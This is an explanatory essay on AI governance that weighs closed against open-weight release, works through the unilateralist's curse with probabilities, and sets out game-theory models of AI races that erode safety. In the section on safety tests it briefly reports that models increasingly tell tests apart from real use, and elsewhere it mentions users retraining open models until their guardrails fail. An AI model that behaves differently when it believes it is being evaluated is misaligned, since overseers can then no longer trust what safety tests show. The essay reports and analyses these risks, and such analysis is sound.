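# The dangers of unilateral decisions about AI, centralised or decentralised, and the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety

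## Who decides how AI affects everyone, and what the argument claims

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing text and computer code to analysing images. Almost a billion people were using such systems at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Usually a single company, and occasionally a government, decides what a system can do and who gets it, and few of the people affected have any say.

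According to one argument about AI governance, unilateral decisions about AI are dangerous whether control is centralised or decentralised. When a few organisations keep the strongest systems to themselves, they compete for supremacy and neglect safety. Dangerous tools reach people who mean harm when developers publish their systems for anyone to use, and nobody can take those systems back.

### Weights, frontier developers and safety tests

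An AI model of this kind is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units connected to each other. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The final weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone who has a copy of them and computers to run them on has the model.

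A model's weights are expensive to produce, although copying them costs little. Pre-training, the long first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds models at or near the highest current level of capability, and the number of such developers depends on where one draws the line. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says five companies control the models on which others build, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists language models from twelve developers, not all of them at the frontier. Only a few countries, including the United States and China, have companies that can train models at the largest scale.

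Developers usually run safety tests before releasing a model. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. In others, called red-teaming, testers try to trick the model past its safeguards. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks that set out what they will do depending on test results. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards and security for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model could open entirely new routes, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until its safeguards meet a stated standard.

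These frameworks are largely voluntary, and the company that wants to sell the model also sets the thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little outside checking of whether companies follow their frameworks. It also found that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. So even a conscientious developer has to judge how much testing is enough, and there is no agreed point at which it must stop.

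### Who takes which decision

Five decisions matter here: whether to train a stronger model, use it inside the company, sell access to it, publish its weights, and order it withdrawn. The developer makes the first four. Outsiders know least about internal use, because a company can use a model for its own research without the public or policymakers seeing it.

Developers can choose how much access to give to a model. They can keep it private, let people use it through an app, or let customers' own programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API). They can also let customers adapt the model through the API. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights and can monitor how people use the model, tighten its safeguards or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. Most such models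 are not fully open source, because the developers hold back the training data and code.

A company can make fine-grained choices among these options. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic opened its model Claude Fable 5 to all users but kept a second model, Claude Mythos 5, for partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company's staff, two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal way to defeat them. Anthropic still decided which model to open to the public and which to keep for partners.

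Within days, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic turned both models off for every customer in the world because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers outside the United States had no part in either decision.

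An example of an open release is OpenAI's publication of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight models since 2019. Before publishing them, OpenAI retrained copies for harmful purposes to see what an attacker might get out of them, and reported that these copies stayed below its threshold for high capability. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the test and decided to publish.

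Governments regulate these decisions more than they make them. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on transparency, copyright and safety, and California's SB 53 sets transparency rules for safety frameworks and incident reports. A US executive order of June 2026 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Practice may be stricter than the order's text, since *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that open-weight models are harder for the federal government to regulate because Supreme Court rulings have left it only a narrow path to do so.

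### Ovadya's two bad paths and his third

In his *Journal of Democracy* essay *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Aviv Ovadya (2023) warned that AI on its present course could lead to either of two bad futures. In "autocratic centralization", powerful companies or authoritarian countries "unilaterally control extraordinarily powerful AI systems". In "ungovernable decentralization", everyone has unrestricted access to these systems, without guardrails, and people use them to do massive and irreversible harm.

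Somebody has to choose the principles that an AI system follows, and at present companies mainly do. Ovadya argues that organisations and governments with different values therefore race to make the most powerful systems follow their own, and that "one casualty of this race is likely to be critical guardrails". He gives this point one sentence, and offers no model of how the race works and no example of a developer dropping a safeguard because a rival was close.

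He argues that with open release, "a single actor could irreversibly impact the entire planet", for two reasons. Users may be able to retrain an open system until its guardrails no longer hold, as people had already done by 2023 with some of the most powerful open models. Nobody can "unrelease" a system after its developer has shared it. He also acknowledges that openness weakens central corporate control and makes research easier.

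Ovadya proposes a third path, which he calls "combined democratic centralization and democratic decentralization". He never specifies exactly which powers would be centralised and which decentralised, but he is clearer about the method. Companies and governments would put hard questions to assemblies of people chosen by lot. He does not want governments simply to take charge of the companies, because political leaders, including elected ones, have bad incentives too. He would also limit global agreements to matters that significantly affect everyone.

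A month later he estimated the risk in a contribution to Imagining the Digital Future, which had asked how AI would change life by 2040. He thought a dystopian outcome was more than 95% likely without far greater effort than he had yet seen. He thought the chance could fall to 10% if societies spent even a tenth of what goes into AI advances on democratic institutions, safety and international agreements. He showed no calculation for either figure, so they are best read as showing how alarmed he was.

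### Companies that answer to nobody

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sets out the worry about companies more fully. It distinguishes four things AI companies may mean when they promise to "democratise" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits, or giving more people influence over decisions about it. The paper argues that the last of these, democratic governance, takes precedence, because the public might well vote to restrict access. For example, a tool for discovering drugs directly benefits fairly few researchers, and others can easily use it to find new poisons. A democratic decision could restrict the tool to a few designated users while the medicines go to everyone who needs them.

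They were concerned that individual companies hold unchecked control over a transformative technology and decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, while fierce competition rewards reckless choices. Their example was the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they traced largely to cost-cutting by BP, including its failure to put proper risk controls in place. They wrote that it is "reasonable to assume" AI developers would also make rash decisions under competition and large financial incentives.

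They present this as an assumption, and the comparison with BP supports only part of their argument. BP's case shows that one firm able to decide for itself can skimp on precautions and harm many outsiders, but not that a close rival caused the skimping, which the argument about races requires. Ovadya is also an author of both papers, so their agreement adds little support.

Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", and gave this as a reason for publishing his company's image generator. Seger and her co-authors found this odd, because he did not address who should make a decision of that size, and in this case Stability AI made it.

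### Why "unilateral" and "centralised" are different things

The Stability AI case is confusing only if one word has to cover two properties. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, define a unilateral authority as a body that faces no "meaningful checks on its power" over some defined range of matters, and so needs nobody's approval for what it decides there. The definition is relative. A company may face binding rules on accounting or privacy and still be a unilateral authority over when it releases a model. Nor does the number of people in the room matter: a board of twelve that votes on every release is unilateral if nobody outside can stop it. (The paper uses this condition as the bottom of a scale that rises towards full democratic control.)

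A unilateral decision is one that an actor can take without anyone else's approval, even though it affects others. Under centralised control, a few companies or governments hold the most capable AI systems and decide how people may use them. Under decentralised access, anyone can obtain and run capable systems, so no single body can limit their use. Either arrangement can result from a unilateral decision or from one that others approved.

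| | A few organisations hold the model | Anyone can obtain and run the model |
|---|---|---|
| One actor decides alone | A company sells access and sets the terms, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 | A developer publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss |
| Others must agree | A public body licenses a few operators to run a risky system for everyone's benefit | A public process approves publication |

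An open release is thus a unilateral decision with decentralised effects. It lets people use the model without giving them a say in the decisions that produced it. Scott (2026) criticised the Open Weights letter, a public appeal for open release, on these grounds, arguing that publication gives people access to a corporate product without giving workers or affected communities meaningful power to govern it.

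Critics of closed systems also tend to conflate how decisions about AI are made with where control ends up. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) criticises how private firms decide, objecting that they make decisions of "genuine constitutional consequence behind closed doors". It also criticises where control ends up, calling a world dominated by frontier models authoritarian in structure whatever the intentions of the people in charge. Publishing the weights would address the concentration of control but not how firms make decisions.

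Ovadya's two bad paths are both in the top row of the table, and his third path moves to the bottom row. His remedy changes who decides but leaves open how widely access should spread. Centralised control, unlike open release, does make it possible to shut off a model. The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on systems it controlled. If the weights had been public, neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have switched off the copies.

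### The argument as four claims

Put together, the argument rests on four claims, and each could be true or false without the others.

1. Actors who decide alone err towards action. If several developers could each take a risky step and none needs the others' consent, a single yes is enough for it to happen. The claim covers decisions to go ahead. The Commerce Department also acted alone in June, and what it did was stop something.

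2. Competition lowers safety. An AI race is a contest in which the prize for being first leads each competitor to value speed. Cutting corners means spending less on testing and safeguards, in time or resources, than the developer would if no rival were close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes only as far as stating that the pace of development "can create pressure to prioritise speed over risk management". To establish more, one has to separate the effect of rivals from carelessness that a developer would have shown anyway.

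3. Concentrated control feeds the race. This is the least obvious of the four, since a lone leader with no one near it ought to have time to be careful. The claim depends on the size of the prize: the more power that comes with holding the strongest systems, the harder others will push to get there first, states included.

4. Open release is irreversible and has armed malicious users. The first half follows from how easily people copy files. The second is a matter of record, and turns on what attackers did with published models and whether they could have managed without them.

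Claims 3 and 4 support opposite policies. Claim 3 alone is a reason to publish weights, so that nobody can monopolise them, while claim 4 alone is a reason to keep the strongest models in few hands. Neither claim is enough by itself to show that disaster would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is "automatically safe". It also argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, because one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

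Ovadya's third path depends on both claims 3 and 4. It also assumes that a joint process would decide better than the companies do, and soon enough to matter, which none of the four claims establishes. He acknowledged that AI was advancing far faster than the democratic institutions he hoped would govern it.

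## Why actors who decide alone go ahead too often

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that actors who decide alone err towards action even when none of them is reckless and all want what is best for everyone. In one of its examples, any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each country judges separately whether spraying would do more good than harm. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides in favour, so the climate cools for the whole world.

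When any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, they take harmful steps too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. This is called the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever has most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much.

### The model

Suppose N actors can each take some step, and its effects are the same whoever takes it. The step has a true value for the common good, V*, which is positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each actor forms an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error d, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and an actor is as likely to guess too low as too high.

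Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. An actor holds back when V* + d is zero or less, which means that d is no larger than −V*. The probability of that is F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and the probability that at least one goes ahead is what remains:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose a step is harmful, with V* = −1, and actors' errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error of judgement. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 82% with ten. These figures are calculated from the model and don't measure how often real actors err.

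The same errors rarely stop a good step. If V* were +1, the step would fail to happen only if all five actors misjudged it as harmful, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000. So the group is biased towards action even though no individual is. The highest estimate decides whether the step happens, and it rises further above the truth as the group grows, whereas the average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth.

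Small individual chances of error also add up. If each of 100 scientists had only a 1% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one would do it would be 63%. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether synthesising horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, in a laboratory was such a case.

The clearest historical example in the 2016 paper is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The case illustrates the paper's model well but is weak evidence for it, because the model assumes that the others considered the step and judged it harmful, and they may never have thought about it.

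### One decider compared with a vote

If the same five actors held a majority vote and abided by it, the harmful step would go ahead only when at least three of them made the same mistake. The chance of that is about 3%, compared with 58% when each can act alone. If they pooled their information and acted on the average of their estimates, the chance would be about 1%.

The actors could also let one of them decide for the group. Bostrom and colleagues considered letting the tallest person choose, to show that almost any rule would do. This removes the selection effect, because the group no longer acts on whichever estimate is highest. But the tallest person can still misjudge, so the chance of a harmful step is 16%, about five times the chance under the vote.

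A single decider can still be biased. If it has a stake in the outcome and overrates the step by half a unit, the chance that it goes ahead rises from 16% to 31%. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to avoid having many independent deciders, but it gives only limited support for having just one. A company or government with sole control of the strongest AI systems would avoid the curse, but it would have nobody to correct its mistakes.

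### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who could go ahead alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe several ways to comply.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail because the actors do not know who the others are, or because the information is dangerous to share. People also keep disagreeing after hearing the same facts.

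Actors who cannot talk to each other can require a higher estimate of a step's value before they act. A careful bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth, because winning would mean everyone else thought it was worth less. Likewise, an actor considering going ahead alone should ask what the step's value probably is, given that all the others have looked at it and declined. Suppose the true values of possible steps and the errors in estimating them both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The best rule is then to go ahead only if the estimate exceeds zero when there is one actor, 0.54 when there are two, and 1 when there are four.

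With four actors and V* = −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance of a harmful step from 50% to about 9%. But all four would also hold back from a good step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen if they followed their first impressions.

Actors who have the same goals and evidence of the same quality, but cannot communicate, have no reason to cheat on the best such rule they can share. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that this rule is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone. He noted that they might do better still if they could take different roles, for example by designating one of them to decide.

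The essay *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* works out what fully rational actors would do in a simpler version of the problem. A scientific paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist's impression of it is right 75% of the time. Suppose one of three scientists thinks publishing would be good. Her choice matters only if the other two stay silent. If they are silent because they think publication would be harmful, the evidence is two against one and the chance that publication is good is only 25%, so she stays silent too.

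But the others can reason in the same way. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, their silence carries no information, and she should go back to trusting her own impression. The scientists can escape this loop by deciding at random whether to publish. If there are fifteen of them, each one who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15%.

On these numbers, a harmful paper comes out about 43% of the time if each of the fifteen reasons well in isolation, against 99% if they all follow their impressions. A majority vote would let it through less than 2% of the time, so reasoning well alone helps a good deal, but much less than talking to the others. The essay cites research on US federal auctions in which firms bid much as they should under the theory. But those firms lost their own money when they made mistakes, whereas much of the harm from a developer's misjudged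 release falls on others.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this kind of reasoning reliably, so they also suggest following a group rule even when one privately disagrees. The rule may be an existing law or custom, or a vote among those able to act. Someone who cannot consult the others can imagine the vote and act only if they expect it to pass. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

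Deciding who gets a vote is harder. If only those able to take the step can vote, the result may lean towards action, because people who thought the step was bad may never have acquired the means to take it. A vote among AI developers would leave out anyone who had decided that building such systems was too dangerous, as well as the public, who bear the consequences. Some participants may also want a vote but be unwilling to accept defeat, as when one of five countries intends to go ahead whatever the others decide.

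### When one actor can stop the rest

The same effect can also block worthwhile actions. When a joint effort needs everyone's agreement, a single refusal can stop it, so the most pessimistic actor decides. If five parties must all consent to a measure with a true value of +1, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58%, the same figure as before. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what would be best.

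Because of this reversal, an attempt to lift the curse can cause the opposite error. If publishing an AI model required every other developer's consent, they would block too many useful releases. A safety agreement that takes effect only when every developer has signed it would fail too often for the same reason. A government that can force a company to withdraw a model, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, holds a similar veto. If several governments had that power over the same model, the most worried one would decide, and beneficial models would go offline too often. A majority rule avoids both errors better than a rule that lets any one party act alone or veto.

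### Publishing model weights

Developers who can publish their models' weights are in much the position that the unilateralist's curse describes. Each developer decides for itself whether to publish and has no common standards to go by, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out. As a remedy, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. The curse is worse when nobody can undo the step, and even the signatories of the Open Weights letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, accept that developers can't control weights once they are released.

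Informed people also disagree about whether V* is positive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed the letter, which urged Washington not to restrict open weights, and that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei opposes a ban and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic's position on open weights sets out his worry that a sufficiently capable model might let attackers quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses, while defences would take years to put in place. He wants developers to test for this before release.

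*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models that significantly help amateurs to make biological weapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. The essay still favours release, because open models reduce larger risks that come later, above all the risk of losing control of AI. A low enough estimate of those later risks would reverse that conclusion.

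N is the number of developers that could publish a model with the dangerous ability in question without anyone being able to stop them. It is smallest for abilities that only the best models have. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the market for open ones as far more crowded. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists at least seven developers that published open-weight models between late January and early March 2026, including Arcee AI, MiniMax, Cohere and Ant Group. Several of these models were small, so not all of these developers count towards N for a frontier ability.

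They may soon belong in it. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In the worked example, if the number of developers with a dangerous ability grows from four today to ten next year, the chance that at least one publishes it rises from 50% to 82%.

That comparison holds V* fixed, but in reality V* changes too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable one, such as theft or a rival's release. After one developer has published a model, releasing a similar one does less additional harm, so a second developer's restraint prevents less. The curse applies most directly to the first release at a given level of ability.

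National law would reduce N, the number of actors who can decide alone, only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if everyone defers to their own government, the same problem arises among governments, and the one with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it. The Open Weights letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones.

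The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but AI developers' errors surely are not. Developers read the same research, run similar tests and judge a new model against those already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the tests that OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss-120b. On questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. If the questions don't measure the real danger, every developer that relies on them will be wrong in the same direction.

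The model can include correlation between actors' errors directly. The table gives the calculated chance that five actors take a harmful step with V* = −1 when their errors are independent, when any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and when all their errors are identical.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 41% | 16% |
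| A majority of the five | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| One chosen in advance | 16% | 16% | 16% |

When five developers' judgments are correlated, the group is less likely to include one who is far too optimistic, so the curse is weaker. Voting also helps less, because it adds less to what any one of them already thought. In the last column it makes no difference who decides.

A bias that all developers share is worse. Suppose that each of them overrates the benefits of release by half a unit because each gains from it, and that their errors are otherwise independent. The chance of a harmful release is then 84% if any one can act, and a majority vote among the five would still approve it 17% of the time. So a vote among developers is a weaker safeguard than the figure of 3% suggests. People who use other tests, or have no stake in the release, would improve the decision more than another developer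 would. (Competitors who knowingly put their own gain first are a different problem, and the curse does not need them.)

This reasoning applies to training powerful systems as well as publishing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that even responsible developers will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may then determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But 72 is far too high a value for N, because a project that aims to build such a system may be far from able to do so.

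### Is unilateral action mostly good?

Hornbein's essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that a general principle of conformity would do more harm than the curse does. Deference to the majority, group loyalty and fear of punishment for dissent already strongly discourage people from acting alone. Better ways of doing things are also hard to work out, so another reason to hold back would slow progress everywhere. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons, Hornbein thinks that the dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone matter little. He concludes that people who want to stop something should point to the specific harm it would do.

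The essay's heroes include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. They show that acting alone can be admirable, but most of them do not fit the model. Schindler and Tubman defied people who were not trying to serve the common good. Petrov stopped a process instead of starting one, by declining to pass on an alarm. The essay's point about weapons is also doubtful, because altruists have acted alone on weapons technology. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functioned and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were wrong.

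Hornbein's argument is stronger about history in general, and the paper largely agrees that much recognised progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admits that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several explanations for why acting alone seems to have worked well in the past. People may remember the lone actions that succeeded and forget those that failed. Humanity may in effect have made one large bet on science and been lucky. Or past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. In that last case, removing the curse while the hostility remains would make things worse. Applying the paper's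 principle of conformity well therefore depends on judging whether a particular field already leans towards too much action or too little. Regulators who are blamed mostly for what they allow, and seldom for what they prevent, probably lean towards the status quo. An AI company with a finished product and investors to satisfy probably leans towards release.

Whistleblowers are a harder case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, and most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. That could justify the leak, but it weakens the theory, because the result then depends on who is counted. The 2013 version also warns that the principle helps already powerful groups act together, and society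 may be better off if the members of a criminal cartel each act as they please. A pact among the largest AI companies to withhold their models could prevent a disaster or protect their profits.

A comment on Hornbein's essay suggests a compromise in which people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." They should form their own views, since a group learns little from members who repeat each other, and combine those views before taking an important step. This answers much of the worry about conformity, but it requires a way to combine the views in time, which AI developers mostly lack.

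### Where institutions already help

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the original paper's reasoning and asks how often it matters in practice. He thinks society usually copes. No single city is likely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries negotiate over such things and share their information and estimates in the process. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on even if it may have side effects, since later testing is meant to catch them. Markets rely on entrepreneurs who try what most people think will fail.

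In his view, the curse matters most where such protections are missing. Examples include rare disasters, for which societies prepare badly, areas with weak regulation, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and new technologies that a large company can spread to many people before regulators respond. He put future AI in all three categories but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016. Ten years later, the European Union and California have laws on advanced AI, but publishing a model's weights has no equivalent of the later stages of a drug trial, when someone other than the developer can still say no.

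Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason to rely on society's usual response. Governments prepare badly for disasters but react quickly after one happens. Criminals using open models would cause some costly hacks, or a small biological attack, and governments would then ban such models long before anything worse happened. On this view, fighting for restrictions in advance is a waste of effort.

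The argument depends on a small disaster coming first. The essay acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that AI might go from making them slightly more effective to making them a thousand times more effective before anyone attempts one. A ban would also come too late for models already published.

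## Mathematical models of how a race lowers safety

The unilateralist's curse requires someone to overestimate the value of a harmful step. An AI race can do damage even if every developer estimates the danger correctly and dislikes it. Each may still cut corners, because slightly less safety improves its chance of coming first and its rivals are doing the same.

Economists and philosophers analyse such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models show what must be true for competition to lower safety, but they are not evidence that AI developers behave as the models assume. Surprisingly, in these models better information can make a race more dangerous, and extra competitors occasionally make it safer.

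### Giving up safety to come first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and only its AI comes into use. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

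µ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only a tenth of the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 0.5, a team without precautions beats any fully careful team, however skilled.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

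Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, whatever the number of teams. The team values its own win at s and a rival's win at s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, whenever the cut makes it win instead of a rival. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

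Teams go on cutting until benefit and cost are equal, at se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. This is the Nash equilibrium of the race. Safety rises with the importance of skill and falls with enmity and the number of teams.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each of the five has an expected payoff of 0.08, which is a one-in-five chance of winning multiplied by 0.4. Each would expect 0.20 if they all stayed fully safe, but no team can raise its own payoff by being more careful alone.

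In this model, a team without rivals has no reason to give up any safety. All the risk comes from competition because the model leaves out every other source of carelessness, such as laziness or a tight budget. It therefore cannot show how much of a real developer's carelessness is due to its rivals.

### Why information can hurt

In a second version, each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). For a weak team this is tiny, so lowering its safety costs it almost nothing in expectation, while the chance of slipping past a slightly stronger rival is worth having. Balancing cost and benefit as before gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which the chosen safety level rises with capability. The solution is

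s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take large risks and strong ones smaller risks. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each chooses s = x/2. The stronger of the two wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33%.

When every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Its payoff is then at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. These are equal at s = Δ/e, which is therefore the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. The leader can be careful when it is far ahead, but has to drop nearly all its precautions when a rival is just behind. With n teams the average gap is µ/(n + 1), so for µ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33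 with five.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from these formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because each team then has to choose one safety level for every situation. If it cut safety, the cut would also apply when it was going to win comfortably, and would only add risk in that case. A team with this information can limit its cuts to situations where it is weak or a rival is close, and it then takes a great deal of risk.

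The zero risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 makes ignorance look safer than it usually is, because it occurs only when µ is at least 2. With µ = 1 and the same enmity, two ignorant teams have a 50% chance of disaster, compared with 67% if each team knows only its own capability or if everyone's capability is public. More information can also reduce the risk. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability have a 78% chance of disaster, and publishing everyone's capability would reduce it to 67%.

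Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At µ = 2, adding teams raises the chance of disaster, as the table shows.

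In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Frontier developers now test each other's released models, so they are probably nearer to the case where everyone's capability is known, although they can still hide unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and steering research towards methods where skipping precautions saves little time. They also suggest that teams might keep their capabilities secret when skill or enmity is high, but warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

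### Why firms race for something they would rather nobody built

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team chooses how careful to be but has no budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on safety lowers the risk that AGI leads to "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

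In one model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does. The extra danger comes entirely from how firms divide their resources between speed and safety, because the industry's total resources are unchanged.

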